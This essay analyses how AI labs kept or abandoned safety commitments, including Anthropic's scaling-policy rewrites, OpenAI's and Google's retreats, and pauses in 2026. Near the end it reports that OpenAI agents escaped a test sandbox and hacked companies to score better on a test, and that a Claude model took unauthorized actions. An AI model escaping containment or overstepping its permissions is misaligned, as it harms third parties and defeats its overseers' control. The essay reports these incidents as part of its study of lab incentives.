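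Commercial incentives don't fully predict what a lab will study. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, accounted for 24 percent of the papers, although customers rarely notice it. Delaney and colleagues suggested that it helps with hiring, which would support Amodei's account, and that it may also reflect Anthropic's values, since Anthropic wrote most of these papers. They also expected companies to keep neglecting research on deliberately misaligned models, but in 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had teams of researchers try to discover it.

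In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks, then measured how much attention each group gave each topic relative to its total output.

| Topic | Company papers | Per 1,000 company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
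|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 6 | 53 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5 | 53 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Companies wrote about errors at twice the universities' rate and about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. This is consistent with companies favoring problems that annoy their own customers. But universities have medical schools, which could explain their greater interest in medicine, and the two groups gave about equal attention to persuasion and flattery. The counts are also small and leave out research that companies don't publish.

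Strauss and colleagues found that 16 percent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. They attributed the companies' choice of topics partly to commercial pressure and partly to a long-standing concern with human extinction, which leads researchers to study models in the laboratory rather than products in use. Some neglect of everyday harms may therefore come from researchers' moral priorities rather than from a profit motive.

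Liability can also discourage a company from studying harm. Delaney and colleagues noted that a company is more likely to be found negligent after an accident if there is proof it knew about the danger. Strauss and colleagues made a similar point about records of how people use AI products, which could reveal bias or manipulation that no company wants to make public. They recommended giving outside researchers access to these records and protecting companies that share them from some legal claims.

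## AI lab promises that were rewritten when they became costly

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause AI development if its safeguards fell behind its models, though customers have almost no reason to pay for such a pause. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, which is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. Eleven other companies have since adopted one. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise with a weaker one. By then OpenAI and Google had also retreated from earlier promises.

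The labs had mostly justified these promises by citing danger or principle. This makes the promises a useful comparison for programs that companies defended as profitable, since both came under similar commercial pressure.

### How the 2023 promise worked

Anthropic modeled its scaling policy on biology laboratories, which handle more dangerous germs under stricter containment. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Once a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed the next level's safeguards before it went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a pause commitment, a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

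Anthropic justified its 2023 safety policy by pointing to the dangers of AI, but it also expected commercial incentives to support the policy. In its announcement, it wrote that the policy would push it to solve safety problems in order to "unlock further scaling", so keeping the promise would let it build and sell the next model. It also wrote that wide adoption might start a race to the top, and it assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the products they were using.

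The arrangement worked while the safeguards were achievable. Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic. He credits the policy with making Claude much harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help. The filters responsible for this required work from many busy teams. Engineers had to run them cheaply in every product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were refused, and partners that sold Claude had to install the same filters. A public promise gave those teams a shared reason to cooperate.

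Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect on May 22, 2025. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed them so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It argued that the dangers at this level came mainly from outsiders misusing the product. That may be right, but the company changed the standard just before it applied. Two months before that change, it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, calling the promise an unnecessary complication.

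### How the escape clause widened

Anthropic's promise also had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the clause from the first two versions of the policy. Both work at GovAI, which studies AI governance, but they were writing in a personal capacity.

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its safety rules only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation where "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but where AI could also help with defense. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer would soon pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

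The first clause applied only in something close to a war, while the second could apply whenever a competitor was careless, which is common in a race. The change made all of Anthropic's safeguards conditional on its rivals' behavior, at least in principle, but it appeared in a footnote. Anthropic left it out of its list of the most notable changes in the October 2024 version and described the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards as unchanged.

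### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic never invoked the escape clause. It rewrote the whole policy instead, and version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 safeguards already in use | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
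| Protection against theft by governments | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold removed |
| Future safeguards | Set out as levels the company must reach | Set out in a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals |
| Public reporting | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |

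Anthropic says the Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments" but that it will grade its own progress in public. In the Risk Reports, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If that explanation relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to watch over the company's mission.

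An appendix lists the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both involve a model that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of a large team of top researchers. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard a competitor adopts, if it can at a similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

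Anthropic loses the least business from a delay in exactly these two situations. A company with a long lead loses few customers by waiting, and rivals who are all equally careful can't undercut a company that waits. The shortfall in the survival formula is small in both cases. A single careless rival close behind is enough to release Anthropic from both promises, and the temptation to cut corners would be strongest then.

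### Anthropic's two reasons

The first reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected this situation, which it conceded had not yet arisen.

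Whether the argument works depends on how much risk a pause would remove and how much it would add by letting less careful labs take the lead. Suppose Anthropic's next models would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and a pause would remove that point. The pause would do harm if it made rivals' models two points more dangerous, but it would do good if the increase were only half a point. Anthropic did not estimate either figure in the policy, and it has a financial interest in believing that the added risk is large.

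The second reason was that the old rules gave Anthropic a strong motive not to admit danger, because it had to stop work once it declared a threshold crossed. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required the company to show how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold. The timing is equally consistent with Anthropic's account that the rule distorted its judgment and with the company removing a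 rule that was about to apply. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it did not avoid the work altogether.

### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky acknowledged that the next levels would have required Anthropic to protect its models from government-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. He saw no way to achieve that security in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting products so severely that the effect would be similar. The think tank RAND, whose security scale Anthropic uses, has said that nobody can currently achieve the scale's highest level.

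Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Nine months after Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, and even after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger they addressed was either high or low. He expected labs to face this uncertainty for a long time. A company that paused during that time might seem to be raising a false alarm, and he thought some rivals would treat its absence as an opportunity.

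By his account, he wanted the original policy to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test rules that governments could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. It was never meant to bring about a voluntary pause. He thought an ambitious goal that staff could reach would achieve more than an impossible one with a severe penalty attached. He wanted as much risk reduction as possible relative to the burden on the business, partly because he thought burdensome measures with small benefits would turn people against safety work in general.

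Karnofsky works for Anthropic, so his defense is not neutral. But it is unusually useful evidence because he openly describes the commercial cost and still presents the decision as the right one for safety. He also said he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which peaked in the same week, is unlikely to have caused it.

### The people who had relied on the promise

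Some people outside Anthropic had understood its pause commitment as binding. One critic who had discussed the policy with Anthropic employees over several years said none of them had described it as conditional on other labs adopting something similar. They had said only that the company would revise it as it learned more. The critic argued that if the promise had always been conditional, Anthropic could have written that down.

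Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other labs did not follow similar rules. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving a stronger impression. The policy's wording supports the critic for the first year, because an exception for an extreme emergency is very different from a promise that depends on competitors. After October 2024 the wording supports Karnofsky, though the main condition of the promise was in a footnote, where few readers would look for it.

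Anthropic benefited when people mistook its conditional promise for an unconditional one. Those people had a reason to work for the company, recommend it or oppose stricter regulation of it, and Anthropic did little to correct them. When it later withdrew the promise, it faced only the consequences of withdrawing a conditional one.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They agreed that Anthropic faced a real collective action problem, and they had never thought it likely to pause. It could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. They thought an open change with new reporting duties was better than either option. They also valued the promise to match competitors' better safeguards, which they saw as supporting a race to the top.

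They still had several objections. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, but publishing a Risk Report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will not have the same effect. Other companies that had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding new reporting. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

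Their most telling point is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. It could have set a minimum staff or budget for the goals in its Roadmap, or required board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would have cost much or depended on rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

### What changed after February 2026

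Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. That version was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2. These revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others.

- April 2 (3.1): Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and clarified how it would measure faster AI research.
- April 29 (3.2): the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
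- May 26 (3.3): Anthropic revised its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons.
- July 8 (3.4): Anthropic promised to disclose when it blacks out parts of a public report. It also stopped sharing completely uncensored reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance, and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees.

The statement that the company is free to pause adds little protection, because a company can pause without a policy. The Trust's new powers matter more because they let someone other than the chief executive demand an outside opinion.

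Anthropic has also met some of its Roadmap goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks that was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in its reward program for outside testers. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Karnofsky had predicted that staff would work hard toward goals they could reach. But Anthropic chose this goal and judged its own success.

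Another early goal was an internal report on how changes to data storage could improve the company's safeguards. Anthropic completed the report by April and introduced its 30-day storage rule in June, but customers then forced it to withdraw the rule. The Roadmap can start safety work, but it doesn't protect safeguards that customers dislike.

### The threshold Anthropic declared crossed

Anthropic claimed that it would be more honest about danger if honesty had fewer drawbacks. By November 2026 there was a test of this claim, involving the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic regards as the start of a period when AI speeds up its own development.

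Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress seen before such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and progress must look likely to speed up further. Progress compounds, so if models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure, a doubled pace would make them 81 times better (9 × 9) in a year. Under version 3.4, AI assistance doesn't cross the threshold if other factors slow research enough to keep the overall pace steady.

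In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the uncensored report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A gap of 1.5 percent is far too small to measure reliably, so the company's incentives could easily have determined the answer.

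On November 10, in a document for investors ahead of its sale of shares to the public, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Karnofsky had said that such a declaration would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. The new policy does not require Anthropic to stop, but the company must log and monitor its own AI development much more closely, carry out ambitious security research, and submit its reports to outside review. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model at the end of November, and that its shares rose.

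This is some evidence for Anthropic's second reason. Anthropic had found it hard to rule out a lower threshold in February, but it admitted to a higher one in November, once the admission no longer obliged it to stop. However, a company selling shares also has a legal reason to tell investors about serious risks. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the proceeds of the sale at more than $81 billion. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have made the declaration without the sale.

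The declaration also shows that the public now gets only a warning, whereas the old policy tied that warning to an action. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing from Ghosts in the Machine, Anthropic has told investors that it may rewrite the policy again.

### OpenAI's promises

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort over four years. Its stated reason was that such AI could lead to humanity's disempowerment or even extinction.

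In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI closed the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI has never published figures showing how much computing power the work received, though it could say that most of the four years still lay ahead when the team closed.

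The pledge was smaller than it sounded, since it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If that capacity then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the total. OpenAI apparently found even that too much to give up, as the chips had become extremely valuable for training and running products, much as oil had become a better use of BP's money.

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy for catastrophic risks that it first published in December 2023. OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than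 the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's clause from six months earlier, and OpenAI included its own clause in its public announcement. But they still let the least careful lab influence everyone else's standards. If each lab keeps its safeguards slightly stronger than those of a rival that has weakened its own, all of them can end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

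In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, filed in November 2025, the mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence of a retreat on safety than it may seem, because the new wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter and no particular safeguard depended on the old sentence. The removal of the phrase about financial return is at least as interesting, because it came just after OpenAI finished turning its business into a company that can give investors an ordinary return.

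### Google's weapons pledge and xAI's honesty threshold

In June 2018, after employees protested Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google presented the list as a matter of ethics, but it also had a business reason, since it risked losing engineers who were hard to replace.

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the list with a general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The change removed an obstacle to military contracts, which rivals were by then pursuing, though Google can argue that helping democratic governments defend themselves is also a moral aim.

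Anthropic's pledge to pause was supposed to make the world safer, so its value depended on what other labs did. Google's pledge not to build weapons could rest on the view that such work is wrong whoever else does it, and a competitor's decision doesn't weaken that view. Google dropped the pledge anyway, and the explanation was again competition.

Elon Musk's xAI made a promise that was unlikely to cost it much. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would finish the revision within three months, but it didn't publish the framework until August. To guard against losing control of its AI, xAI promised to release only models that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes to be true.

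xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43 percent for Grok 4, the model it was already selling. Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, was less honest, with a rate of 49 percent in its reasoning mode, but it still met the company's limit, so xAI had no need to weaken its promise. A firm can avoid breaking a promise by setting a limit that its products already meet, and a count of broken promises would then make it look more reliable than a lab that set a stricter limit and missed it.

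### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published an AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

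Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on published policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a C, and then Meta. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute's letter grades are best treated as opinions. The institute is not neutral, since it organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, and several of its reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral also objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for anyone to modify. The finding about pause commitments is easier to check because the old and new policies are public, and Anthropic's policies support it.

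The four companies that had weakened their pause commitments were also the four with the highest grades. A lab has to make a demanding promise before it can weaken one, so the number of promises a lab has weakened is a poor measure of how dangerous it is compared with other labs.

### Whether the profit argument was to blame

| Promise | First justification | What happened | Reason given for the change |
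|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause commitment (2023) | Danger, with profit as an added incentive | Mostly removed in 2026 | Rivals would take the lead, and the rule discouraged honesty |
| OpenAI's computing power for alignment (2023) | Danger | Reportedly never delivered | None |
| OpenAI's required safeguards (2023) | Danger | Escape clause added in 2025 | Rivals might release unsafe systems |
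| "Safely" in OpenAI's mission | Principle | Gone from the tax return filed in 2025 | None in the return |
| Google's pledge on weapons (2018) | Principle, after staff protests | Removed in 2025 | Global competition |
| xAI's honesty threshold (2025) | Danger | Too loose to require a change | Not applicable |

The labs weakened or abandoned most of these promises, though profit was not the main justification for any of them. A commitment can therefore fail without anyone having presented it as profitable. This rules out the strongest form of the claim against making a business case for safety, which is that safety commitments collapse because people talk about profit.

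Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards in its policy, which it had already built and could afford, but gave up the later levels, which might have stopped its business for years. It had justified both in the same way, so cost can explain why it kept one and gave up the other, while the justification can't. Feasibility may also explain part of the difference, since no lab could have met the highest security standard in the time available at any price. But a pause was always feasible, and Anthropic declined to promise one because of what it would lose.

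Competition can also weaken a promise justified by danger. The earlier examples treated M, the sum that decision-makers will forgo for moral reasons, as fixed. Anthropic's argument implies that M falls when rivals are careless, because a pause that doesn't make the world safer is no longer worth a sacrifice. Competition then raises the cost of the commitment and also weakens the moral reason to bear it. The argument may be correct, but every lab in the race can use it at the same time to justify continuing.

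The labs' talk of danger may never have been sincere. They may have made these promises to attract staff or to discourage regulation while Congress was holding hearings on AI. If so, the promises had a hidden business case and failed when it did. This is more plausible for promises that required nothing of the labs when they made them. It would still be bad news for anyone who hopes to make commitments last by having companies describe them in moral terms, since these companies had already done so.

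Justifying a safety promise by profit could still make withdrawing it faster or less embarrassing. The table includes only promises that changed or attracted criticism, so we can't use it to estimate how often promises justified by danger survive. There is also no matching set of pause commitments that labs justified by profit, and there may never be one, because it is hard to argue that a company will make money by stopping work. Finding out whether moral reasons ever outweigh a large commercial loss requires looking at decisions where a lab gave up the money.

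## Costly safety decisions that AI labs did take

In 2026, Anthropic refused terms that would have kept the US military as a customer, held back its strongest model for about four months, and postponed training the next one. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training. These decisions seem to contradict the view that companies protect safety only while doing so is profitable.

Such a decision has three possible explanations. The lab's leaders may have accepted a loss for moral reasons (M in the survival formula). They may have expected the decision to be profitable indirectly, through reputation, recruitment or milder regulation. Or the danger may have threatened the lab itself, for instance through lawsuits if its AI attacked another company. Only the moral explanation involves a real sacrifice, because in the other two cases the safeguard was still profitable in ways outsiders couldn't see.

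The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to read the forecasts that executives saw before they decided, but labs don't publish them. It also helps to know whether a lab acted before anything had gone wrong, and whether it kept to its decision after the expected benefit failed to appear.

### The Pentagon's terms

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off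 from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the blacklisting could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A court report on ArcaMax says more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about staying and one had paused talks on a $50 million contract. In the same report, Anthropic's lawyer gave a wider range for the losses, from hundreds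 of millions of dollars to billions.

Anthropic had an incentive to give a high estimate of its losses, since it was asking judges to lift the blacklisting. In April, an appeals court in Washington called the harm "a relatively contained risk", according to the government-technology site MeriTalk. No one has published an audited figure for the loss.

The courts have since split. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and struck down the measures before her. But Hegseth had also blacklisted the company under a second law, and on September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld that decision 2–1 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive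 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The refusal did bring Anthropic some business. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free downloads that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT. But at $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 4.2 million new subscribers to replace $1 billion of yearly revenue. If a third of new users paid, as in Zou's survey, it would need more than 12 million new users. Executives had little reason to expect that many when they refused.

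Business risk also does not explain the whole decision. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and a lethal mistake would have embarrassed Anthropic, which sells its models as reliable. The business-risk argument applies less well to surveillance, where Anthropic's main objection was that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote the existing laws.

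A moral reason therefore fits this case better than the alternatives. Anthropic knew about the threat and had three days to give in. Its new scaling policy, which took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, dropped its commitment to pause because careless rivals would carry on without it. Anthropic still refused the ultimatum, even though rivals were just as ready to replace it at the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the blacklisting. The difference makes sense if Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was worthwhile only if it made the world safer, but thought it was wrong to take part in mass surveillance regardless of who else did.

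The refusal does not seem to have been absolute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions if the military called to ask for permission. The two sides also kept exchanging contract language after the blacklisting, and on March 4 Michael wrote that they were "very close". The limits were also modest, since they existed only in the contract and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude.

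### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not sell them widely until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. The models could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

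In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. By this rough measure, Anthropic's lead over that competitor in this one skill lasted about eight months, and Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for half of that time. Its lead over American rivals was probably shorter, so the delay may have used up a larger share of it.

The delay also benefited Anthropic. Many of its customers run the software that Mythos could break into, so an early release would have endangered them. The delay also gave the company something the government wanted. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model and offered national security agencies free help. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump's ban, Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on Mythos. Anthropic called the talks constructive, and news reports said that the National Security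 Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

Anthropic had the model before the ban, so it can't have planned the delay from the start to repair relations, but it could have extended the delay for that reason. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's costly choices were real sacrifices, but suspects that other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of them. A shortage of computing power would be one, since it would have limited sales anyway.

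Anthropic's internal records could show why it released the models in June. If the company released them as soon as the safeguards passed their tests, safety determined the date. If it was waiting for more chips, or hurried because a rival was about to catch up, safety had less influence on the timing.

### Safeguards that turn biologists away

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block some requests from legitimate scientists. Amodei says the filters are strict enough that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Claude. He has not said how many customers Anthropic has lost as a result. In his reply to a critic, he justified the filters by citing worrying results from trials of how much AI helps people with dangerous biology, and said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for weapons.

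Strict bioterrorism filters pay for themselves only if they attract enough customers to replace the scientists who leave because of them, and few companies choose a chatbot for how well it prevents bioterrorism. Concern for reputation is therefore a weak explanation for filters this strict.

Business risk could explain some of Anthropic's spending on Claude's filters, because an attack traced to Claude could destroy the company. But it would justify only part of the protection they provide, since a pandemic could do far more damage than Anthropic could pay for. If Anthropic spends more on the filters than its possible losses justify, moral reasons probably account for the difference. Measuring that difference would require Anthropic's estimates of the chance of an attack and of the sales lost because of the filters, and neither is public.

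### Pauses after AI agents broke into other companies

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The pause covered some training and lasted two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

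Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks over the summer. Its Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one of two incidents reported in late July. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

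Neither lab has said how much it lost by pausing. Both kept selling the models they already had, so the main loss was time. For a lab three months ahead of its nearest rival, a two-week delay is about 15 percent of its lead.

These pauses are the weakest evidence that the labs acted for moral reasons, because the agents had already broken into other companies' computers. A lab whose agents break into businesses may face lawsuits and lose customers who were about to give those agents access to their systems. Both labs were also reportedly preparing to go public at trillion-dollar valuations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and investors would have wanted to know that the problem was under control.

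A purely commercial lab would have done much the same. That is good for safety, since labs now have a commercial reason to address some dangers. But they have that reason only after an accident that someone can trace to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Anthropic's November delay

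On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, though no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the delay was for at least six weeks and did not affect models already on sale. Amodei wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

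Eadicicco (2026) reported a broader step in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a pause on the general release of the company's new advanced models. The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Halting releases could cost more than delaying training, because it holds back models that may be close to finished.

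Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial" because the leading American labs usually stay within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By his figures, the delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

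The shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. The rise could be evidence that caution is profitable, but Nolan mentions rumors over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have been buying because of those rumors, whatever they thought of the delay.

Anthropic had completed its $81 billion share sale eleven days before the announcement, so getting a higher price for those shares could not have been a motive. But it did need to repair its reputation among people it wants to hire. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on its first day of trading, and a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

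January will be an unusually clear test of Anthropic's reasons for delaying training. Suppose a rival releases a better model in December and Anthropic's safety work is behind schedule. If Anthropic then extends the delay while customers leave and its shares fall, it becomes much more likely that its reasons are moral. If it starts training on time with the work unfinished, six weeks was roughly the longest delay it would accept.

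### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether Anthropic's conduct still matched its reputation. The dispute began when a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. On October 19, Calvin wrote that Anthropic's response to the criticism was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things the company had done, and Amodei replied on X two days later.

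| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, let Claude "lead" 26 percent of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on speeding up AI research | This is ordinary business and came before the call to slow down |
| It dropped its promise to slow or stop alone, and wrote a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
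| It told Congress that Claude's hacking incidents were best explained by a misconfigured test, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and drafted a bill that would override much state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

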